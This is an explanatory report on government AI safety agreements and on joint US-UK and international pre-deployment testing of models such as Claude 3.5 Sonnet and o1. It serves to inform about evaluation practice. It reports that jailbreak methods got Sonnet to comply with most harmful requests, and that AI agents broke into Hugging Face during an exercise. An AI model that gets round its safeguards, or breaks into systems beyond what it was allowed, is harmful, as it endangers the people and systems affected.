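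The two sides presented the dialogue as a contribution to the Roadmap, which they still called essential for limiting divergence, "as appropriate", between their regulatory systems. As part of the first strand, they also published an updated list of AI terms with joint definitions.

Other AI promises in the statement had little to do with safety. American science agencies and Commission departments were to continue joint research on using AI to forecast extreme weather, manage energy and respond to emergencies, with further work on health and agriculture. Together with Britain, Canada and Germany, the two sides would also look for ways to coordinate aid for AI projects in Africa.

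### How this differed from the US-UK memorandum

The Council tried to align EU and US vocabulary and regulatory approaches to AI across many subjects, although only the EU was passing a comprehensive AI law. The US-UK memorandum was narrower, joining two testing bodies to work only on AI safety.

The Council's experts had to find a definition of "risk" that would fit both a European law and an American voluntary framework. The British and American testers had to agree on how to run and score their tests, a much narrower question that they could settle without consulting the EU's 27 member governments.

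## How other AI safety agreements between governments compare

Britain has made AI safety agreements with Canada, Australia and Norway since 2024, and the EU has made one with Japan. The governments mostly promise to share knowledge, including how to test models in the British agreements. Unlike the US-UK memorandum, none of these agreements publicly commits the governments to carry out at least one joint test. The table compares them with a US-UAE working group that deals mainly with chips and investment. "Not mentioned" means the published text or announcement has no term on the subject.

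| Agreement | Date | Bodies named | Information shared | Joint tests | Staff exchange | Standards | Channel for secret material | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Canada partnership | May 2024 | Both countries' AI safety institutes; US AISI | Testing expertise | Not mentioned | Measures to help exchanges and secondments | Regular exchange of information | Not mentioned | Not stated |
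| UK-Canada renewal | October 2026 | No testing body | Frontier capabilities, risks, testing methods | "Coordinated evaluation activities", to be explored | To be explored | Interoperable security standards | Five Eyes | Not stated |
| UK-Australia memorandum | May 2026 | UK AISI; Australian AI Safety Institute | Frontier capabilities, risks, research findings | Not mentioned | Possible later | Best practice for testing | Not mentioned | Not stated |
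| UK-Norway statement | November 2026 | UK AISI; AI Norway; both cybersecurity authorities | Testing practice, capabilities, risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cooperation on international standards | Not mentioned | No |
| EU-Japan joint statement | May 2026 | None in the AI part | AI governance, use of AI in government | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for AI | Not mentioned | Not stated |
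| US-UAE working group | First met March 2026 | No testing body | Technical exchanges | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | UAE to align more with US standards | Not mentioned | Not stated |

Only the Norwegian statement explicitly rules out legal force. The others are very likely non-binding too, because their published terms are mostly plans to cooperate and include nothing a partner could demand.

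### Shared methods and staff exchanges

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the US-UK memorandum and before Canada had opened its institute. The most concrete promise in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) was that UK AISI would let the Canadian institute use part of its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded British supercomputers, for joint research. The two institutes also intended to work with US AISI on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that come to depend on AI, as well as the models themselves.

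Britain's memorandum with Australia is closer to the American one. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two institutes will exchange information on what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks, and work on best practice for testing, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian government also lists joint research on ways to measure and manage risks, and support for the Network. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it probably stood to learn more from the exchange than Britain did.

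Australia and Canada have a similar memorandum. According to the Australian government, it covers exchanging information on risks and evaluations, joint research, and support for international guidelines on testing. The three countries therefore have three bilateral arrangements with much the same content, although all three also belong to the Network.

Governments repeatedly promise to share their methods because they are free to do so, whereas they can't freely share a developer's confidential information. Shared methods can save a new institute months of work, but it still has to persuade developers to let it test unreleased models.

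Staff exchanges are also common in these texts, though the wording has not become firmer over time. In 2024 Britain and Canada said they would "put measures in place" to facilitate exchanges and secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for a partner. In the 2026 renewal they said only that they would explore staff exchanges, which may mean that few people had moved in the meantime. An institute with a small technical staff gives up a lot when it lends out a specialist, and the specialist may need a security clearance to do useful work abroad.

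The 2024 partnership also called for work towards a full memorandum on AI safety. The 2026 text mentions no such memorandum, so the two governments may never have concluded one. They did agree in December 2025 on a computing power partnership involving Britain's National Supercomputing Centre, Narayan said in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

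### Secret reports and security standards in the Canadian renewal

The renewal adds two things that the other agreements lack, according to the text that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished. Britain and Canada plan to improve their information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and to develop interoperable standards for AI security.

The Five Eyes intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand grew out of the 1946 agreement between the American and British codebreaking agencies. The published terms of the US-UK memorandum did not provide for the testing institutes to use intelligence channels, but the Canadian renewal connects AI security with the intelligence partnership.

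The Five Eyes already have secure networks, cleared staff and rules about who may see what, so they can share findings that are too sensitive for ordinary email or a public report. If British testers found a reliable way to make a model write working attack software, for example, they could send the method to Ottawa over these networks. They would still have to follow any contract with the model's developer.

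The text does not specify whether such a report would go only to Canada or to all five partners, including the United States. It also provides no channel for Norway, Japan or the EU's member states, which are outside the Five Eyes. Australia is in the Five Eyes, but the announcements of its memorandum do not mention the channel.

Interoperable standards are meant to help each country recognise security practices that follow the other's standards. For example, a British company that had protected its model against theft under a British standard could show a Canadian customer the same evidence instead of paying for a new audit. This would be a step towards mutual recognition, but the two governments have not promised to accept each other's certificates. The text doesn't name a standard or set a date for one.

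### Norway and Japan: AI testing inside wider technology agreements

Narayan signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* in Oslo on 12 November 2026 with Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister. They made a very cautious commitment, to "explore collaboration" in six "potential areas". Only one of the six concerns UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway. The others include hosting computing equipment, military uses of AI and research policy.

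The institutes are to work through the two countries' cybersecurity authorities for the cybersecurity part of their exchange. Britain's authority, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, so the arrangement includes people who know how to handle secrets, but the statement does not establish a secret channel.

All this cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. The ministers signed two copies of the statement, much as they would a treaty, but under its closing paragraphs it creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law. Britain's August 2026 defence declaration on AI with Ukraine has a similar disclaimer (UK government, 2026).

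The EU's cooperation with Japan looks more like the Trade and Technology Council. Ministers and a Commission vice-president meet and issue a long statement in which AI is one subject among many. At their meeting in Brussels on 5 May 2026, the two sides reaffirmed the signing of a "Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research, innovation and safety. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) does not set out the arrangement's terms or name the bodies that will carry it out.

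The two sides acknowledged the importance of "mutual understanding" of their AI laws. They were more ambitious in other parts of the same statement. They are working towards possible mutual recognition of cybersecurity schemes for internet-connected products, have already tested whether digital student records issued in one place can be verified in the other, and want to make more practical use of an early-warning system for semiconductor shortages.

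The comparison suggests that the EU and Japan are willing to recognise each other's checks when these cover something specific, such as whether a connected doorbell encrypts its data. It is much harder to specify how a general-purpose model has to perform to count as safe, and the two would have to agree on that before either could accept the other's assessment.

### A US-UAE group on chips and investment

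Some intergovernmental agreements on AI have little to do with testing models. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an AI Acceleration Partnership in 2025, and its working group first met in Washington on 26 March 2026. The UAE's investment minister and the US under secretary of state for economic affairs chaired the meeting. Officials from the US Commerce, Energy, Defence and Treasury departments attended, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*.

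The UAE wants American chips for one of the world's largest planned data centres, and it reaffirmed a commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The United States acknowledged that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had made progress on its system for managing sensitive technology. "Security" here seems to mean mainly keeping chips and the software on them away from unauthorised users, which does not require testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

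Yet the United States has more leverage over the UAE than Britain has over its partners or over AI developers, because the UAE needs American approval to import the most advanced chips. If the UAE fails to keep them secure, Washington can refuse further licences, whatever the legal status of the working group.

### Britain's case for working with "middle powers"

On 28 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, explained the reasoning behind the British agreements. She said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Other countries had become more interested in UK AISI after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model that month and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers'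 on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The argument for cooperation is that these countries can pool what each has. Few of them could insist on much if each negotiated alone with an American developer, but several governments that use the same tests and support the same standards are harder to ignore. Britain can contribute its experience of testing. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that the two countries have since issued a joint statement setting out plans to cooperate on research, testing and international standards.

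Kendall also said that this work should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. This is fair, since none of the agreements' published terms requires Britain to exclude the Americans or withhold anything from them. She had good reason to offer the assurance, since five American companies with very large data centres control about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, according to the same report.

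Britain's offer to other middle powers also depends on American companies. The Mythos evaluation attracted interest because UK AISI had access to a powerful American model. If UK AISI lost that access, it could still teach other governments its methods, but it would know less about the newest models. Cooperation among middle powers can give Britain more allies in discussions about standards, but it can't readily replace the relationship with Washington.

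### The US-China channel for incident warnings

Allies that sign these agreements assume that each side benefits when the other's testers improve, but the United States and China can't assume this about each other. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but did not mention testing models together.

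The US and Chinese governments gave almost identical official accounts of their AI talks, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In each, the two countries exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The visible disagreement is about the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government's English text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

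The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that it was unclear at the time when the channel would start, what kinds of incident it would cover and what information each side would provide. Two months later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* still described the details as something to settle in the coming days.

The United States and China scheduled another exchange, which the White House promised "by" November and Beijing promised "in" November. China's commerce ministry said that a first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under this arrangement, though American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether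 they met that day.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement is even less documented than the Norwegian statement, and other governments can't check what the two leaders meant by "involved".

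Rival governments have good reason to start their cooperation with incident warnings. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes as a safety exercise. If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A quick warning from Washington could help prevent retaliation for an accident. Washington would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but could send the warning without showing China the model.

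A joint test by the United States and China would reveal much more, including which methods bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. Either country could use that knowledge to improve its own models or attack the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar distinction in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, without having to let each other examine their warheads.

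Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a warning channel to work, both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Without such reporting, a government might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so technical staff on the other side would need some way to check the explanation.

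The US-China dialogue may still move closer to cooperation between allies. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The countries could discuss this without exchanging models, but binding requirements look unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

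Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Events in November fit his account. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules intended to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips outside the United States, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

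The dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade talks, and their tariff truce was due to expire in January 2027. Trade disputes had already halted the AI part of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal. An incident channel would be most useful when relations were bad, so the governments in the dialogue would have to keep it open even if they suspended the talks that produced it.

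## What the joint US-UK tests of AI models did and found

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two unreleased models and published the results together. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. This went much further than cooperation between the United States and China, which have agreed only to warn each other about AI incidents.

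Newer models surpassed these two long ago, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The reports are still useful because they show in detail how two governments divided the work of testing a model and how much could be concluded from the results.

### Who tested what

The word "joint" slightly overstates how closely the institutes worked together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write in their report on Sonnet that each ran independent tests, and that they worked together to improve the methods and interpret the findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls these "separate but complementary tests". The regulatory news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

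| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection | Findings not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges from Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Public machine-learning tasks from MLAgentBench | 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning |
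| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Publicly known ways of getting past a model's refusals | Publicly known and privately developed ways of doing so |

The two institutes covered mostly the same areas with different tests. US AISI relied largely on tests that anyone could download. UK AISI had written many of its own with help from outside hacking specialists, and the Home Office had helped with a private set of test prompts that asked for assistance with crimes. US AISI also rebuilt its public tests to run on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which is the clearest sign in the reports that the two were sharing methods.

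Private tests matter because a model's training data may include public challenges and their solutions. UK AISI compared Sonnet's results on its public and private hacking challenges and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, which could mean the model had memorised some answers. The institute called the comparison highly uncertain, partly because there were few challenges, but saw some evidence that its broad findings did not depend on memorisation. This offers only slight reassurance about the American results, because every challenge in Cybench was public.

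*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the US-UK testing as an example of collaboration, in which parties pursue a shared goal jointly. It distinguishes this from coordination, in which they pursue the goal independently and in parallel. By these definitions the testing seems to have been a mixture, because the institutes discussed methods and findings with each other but ran their tests in parallel.

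### Access and preparation

The institutes had access to each model for "a limited period" before its release, though neither report gives the number of days. During that period, staff ran practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They fixed the faults they found, then ran the full set of tests. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so they made more corrections and ran all the tests again.

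This preparation takes up much of the time, and it can change the result. A model that can break into a practice network will still fail if the testers' software misreads its commands. The early version of o1 often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

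The version of o1 that the institutes tested also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Their joint evaluation did not cover safeguards, so it could show some of the model's capabilities but not how hard the released version would be to misuse.

### How a model attempted a hacking challenge

For the hacking and software tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions on a computer. The model generated a command, and the testers' software ran it on an isolated machine and returned the output. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

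In a hacking challenge, the model had to find a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in the target system. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per challenge. For their main hacking scores, both institutes counted a challenge as solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. This rule is lenient but sensible for measuring danger, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying until it does.

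UK AISI also graded its challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. Most challenges were at these two levels. A few required a practitioner or an expert, and none required the skills of a state's hackers.

### The scores

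The institutes compared each new model with several that were already public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the June 2024 version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. The table shows the percentage scores of the new model and the best comparison model in each test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
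|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK hacking, non-expert level | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36 | 29 | 46 or 36 | 46 |
| US machine-learning tasks | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK machine learning | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| UK general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

In the American machine-learning tasks, the tested model had to improve another AI model's accuracy or speed. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 matches the best human result. The other rows give the share of tasks solved or of attempts that succeeded.

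The o1 report gives two figures for the model's apprentice-level score, 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. The higher figure is probably right, because the report lists the number of challenges as 13, and six successes out of 13 would be 46 percent, while no whole number of successes gives 36. The institutes published the report within weeks of the model's release, and it has other signs of haste, such as introducing three comparison models and then listing four.

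Sonnet was generally slightly better than its predecessor, but clearly better only in some areas. British testers took a closer look at a few challenges it had failed, giving it hints or correcting its course. One challenge required exploiting three weaknesses in a system. The model consistently found two, but did not get through the third even with hints. Tests like this take more staff time than automated ones, but they give a better idea of what a person with some skill could achieve with the model's help.

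In the hacking tests, o1 beat every comparison model on the American challenges but scored below the upgraded Sonnet on the easier British ones. UK AISI considered the difference on its own tests to be within the margin of error. Readers who saw only one institute's results might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was the better hacker, because the ranking of o1 and Sonnet depended on the choice of challenges.

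For o1, US AISI also had specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and comment on how realistic the challenges were. This made Donelan's comparison between the institutes and the intelligence agencies a little more accurate by the end of 2024, at least on the American side.

All these hacking scores are now badly out of date. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, later models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring a person with more than ten years' experience. An average success rate is a stricter measure than success in any of ten attempts, so progress since the joint tests is larger than a comparison with the table suggests.

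### Biology

Only the American results on biology are public. US AISI asked Sonnet questions about laboratory work and compared its answers with those of human experts with PhD-level training. The model did worse than the experts on laboratory protocols, interpreting scientific figures, and planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. It did about as well as them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use software to analyse them.

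In US AISI's tests, how o1 compared with experts depended on the scoring. On the 33 questions about copying and joining DNA, o1 scored below the experts when the testers counted single answers, but matched them when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The testers also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list. Scores fell in four of the five categories they tried, though many of the wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

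US AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks. To find out, it wanted studies of people doing practical laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Such studies take much longer than a question set and would be hard to fit into a short period of access before release.

### Safeguards

The institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards in different ways, and both found that they could be bypassed. American testers used variants of publicly known methods and got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category they tried. British testers found that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. When they used one known method, Sonnet complied with 78 percent of a set of harmful requests after one attempt at each, and with 98 percent at least once in five attempts. Both institutes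 noted that other public models had similar weaknesses.

This was the most convincing finding of the joint work. The two teams used different sets of methods and judged the answers in their own ways, so a mistake by one team is unlikely to explain the result. The effect was also large, unlike most of the differences between models in the hacking and software tests.

### What a gap of four challenges can show

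The largest gap in o1's favour was on the American hacking challenges, where it scored 45 percent and the best comparison models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, each scored 35 percent. There were 40 challenges, so o1 solved 18 and the other two solved 14 each, a difference of four.

A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different 40 challenges of the same kind. For a success rate p on N challenges, the published figures follow the formula √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)):

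- **o1:** √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) = 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points
- **Upgraded Sonnet or o1-preview:** √(0.35 × 0.65 / 39) = 0.076, or 7.6 points

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11.0 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 points in the other model's favour to 32 points in o1's favour, so the result would be compatible with o1 being much better, no better, or somewhat worse.

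This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because the models attempted the same 40 challenges. US AISI reports that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved. It therefore solved four that Sonnet did not, and the two models had the same result on the other 36. Calculated challenge by challenge, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 39) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The 10-point gap is about twice that, a common threshold for statistical significance.

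But the standard error is a poor guide when the models differ on only four challenges. A safer test is how often equally good models would produce such a result by chance. If each of the four challenges were a coin toss, all four would favour the same model with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. To meet the usual threshold of one in twenty, o1 would have had to solve six challenges that the other model failed, and fail none that the other model solved.

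Luck across the ten attempts also affects the results. Three cryptography challenges were solved only by o1, which solved one of them in just one attempt out of ten. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time. If the test were repeated, the gap could easily be three challenges.

The result is therefore some evidence that o1 was better than the other models at challenges like these, particularly in cryptography, but it can't show by how much or whether the advantage would hold for other kinds of hacking. The reports mention the uncertainty and give standard errors for many of the scores. But someone who read only the headline figures of 45 and 35 percent would probably think the difference was better established than it was.

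### The same model, tested twice

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet again to compare it with o1. The second test also provides an unplanned check on how stable their results were.

| Test of the upgraded Sonnet | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| US machine-learning tasks | 57% | 49% |
| UK hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
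| UK software engineering | 66% | 67% |

Three of the scores hardly changed. The other two changed by eight and ten points, about as much as the gaps between different models. The apprentice-level change probably amounts to one more success, from five out of 14 challenges to six out of 13.

The fall on the machine-learning tasks is harder to explain. In December, US AISI gave the model 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, which should have helped, if anything. The December average covers only eight tasks, although the text refers to nine, but leaving the missing task out of the November average would raise that average to 58 percent and make the fall larger. The public version of the model may have differed slightly from the one tested before release. Changes to the rules for ending an attempt may also have contributed, as may chance.

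These changes occurred within each institute, using its own tests. Results from two institutes with different tests are likely to differ more. The best way to find out how much more would be for each institute to run the other's tests on the same model and compare the scores. The published reports contain few such comparisons. Both institutes used requests from HarmBench, a public collection, in their work on safeguards, but chose and scored the requests differently.

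### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies made improvements as a result, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). They continued to divide the work between the two institutes. At OpenAI, CAISI concentrated on the security of AI agents and UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse.

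In this work, unlike the 2024 tests, the testers had months rather than a short period before a launch, and the companies could fix a fault and have the testers try again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) argues that such continuing work can yield more than one-off tests before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the government teams at critical stages. Both companies have an interest in presenting the work as a success, but OpenAI's argument is plausible because the 2024 testers spent so much of their time getting their own software to work.

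Outsiders learned less from it, however. The companies published the main accounts themselves, without a common set of scores like those in the 2024 reports. NIST's statement came out a week after the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal and is only a few paragraphs long. It repeats the deal's wording about best practices in metrology and does not mention any further joint report.

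UK AISI and CAISI do not seem to have published any later joint evaluations. In 2026, UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but published accounts treat these as British evaluations. CAISI may still have tested the same models or compared notes with UK AISI in private, so the lack of a joint report does not mean the two stopped working together.

CAISI kept testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it had published only two joint reports with the UK institute. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions evaluators from other US agencies but none from Britain.

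Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, one institute might be able to run another's private tests without seeing the questions, which would make it easier to check results across borders. There is no sign yet that CAISI and UK AISI plan to use them this way.

### What the institutes gained by testing together

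Two institutes that test the same model separately can compare their reports afterwards. If they work together before the release, they can also tell each other about faults in their set-ups in time to rerun a test, and make sure that between them they cover each important area. They can give the developer their findings while it can still act on them, as the US and UK institutes did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

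The institutes used only part of this potential in 2024. Neither left whole areas to the other, although Donelan's talk of "dividing and conquering" had suggested they would, and each ran a different set of hacking and software tests. The overlap informed the public by exposing the disagreement about o1 and confirming that Sonnet's safeguards were weak, but it did less to save scarce specialists' time. Biology was the only area where the public depended entirely on one institute's results, because the British institute did not publish its own.

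Both institutes also faced limits that joint testing did not remove. They spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so a determined user with more money might have got more out of the models. UK AISI said it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. The institutes state in both reports that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release.

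No developer is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of a joint test. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released Sonnet, and according to the institutes, the released model still had weak safeguards. Every comparable model had similar problems, and Anthropic may have made changes that nobody reported, so the weak safeguards do not show that it ignored the findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes the joint test as part of the company's efforts to work with outside experts.

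Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a stronger arrangement, in which regulators should eventually decide whether to allow the release of high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. If a test failed to show that a model was acceptably safe, they could require further tests or better protections first. Governments would need legal powers over developers and more reliable tests. For example, a regulator that blocked o1 because of its lead on Cybench would have had to justify the decision by its results on four hacking challenges.

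## What tests run by a network of governments did and found

The American and British institutes ranked o1's hacking ability differently, but they had given it different challenges, so their results could not show how much the way each institute ran its tests mattered. A larger group of governments, known as the Network, studied this question more directly in three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members ran shared tests on the same models and tried to explain why their scores differed. They chose models that were already public and were more interested in how to test than in how well the models did.

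### Ten members and a new name

The testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Network's mission statement (2024) builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit six months earlier. The United States was the first chair. The Network's priorities were AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute.

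In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego. They then renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year.

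According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI also participates in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", a purpose the British account leaves out. Guidance on scoring tests may not achieve all of this, but these aims give Washington a reason to stay in the group.

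In each exercise, one or more lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other members mostly translated test questions, judged the models' answers or helped interpret them, and some ran tests of their own. The exercises used two free software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which both send questions to a model, record its answers and score them.

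| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language tests, 2025 | Agent tests, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking challenges |
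| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Scoring | Automatic, against correct answers | An AI grader and people | AI graders and people; for hacking, whether the model found the flag |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The United States still attended the Network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

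### One maths test, three scores

The pilot produced the clearest example of how a model's score can depend on the tester. Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's publicly downloadable model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the tests.

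All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each new one and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Software picked the final answer out of the model's text and compared it with the correct one. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one.

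To find out why, the institutes exchanged their code and records and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to two technical choices: how much text the model could produce, and how the software found the answer in that text. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of space halfway through a correct calculation. The software may also miss a correct answer written in a different number format from the one it searches for.

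The corrections raised Singapore's score to 96.2 percent. In its first run the model had appeared to get 10.1 percent of the problems wrong, but more than half of those errors came from the set-up. The published margins of error are consistent with a run on all 1,319 problems in the public test, so the corrections changed the result on about 83 of them. If Singapore and the United States had been testing two different models, they might have concluded before the corrections that one made nearly three times as many mistakes as the other.

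The institutes also got different results on a reading test, SQuAD 2.0, this time because they had deliberately written their instructions differently. The test includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompts. The British and Singaporeans gave it only basic instructions.

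The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale where 100 means its answers exactly match the reference answers. All three scores are valid. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the other two may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The institutes suggested reporting results for several levels of effort, which is less misleading than a single number but harder to summarize.

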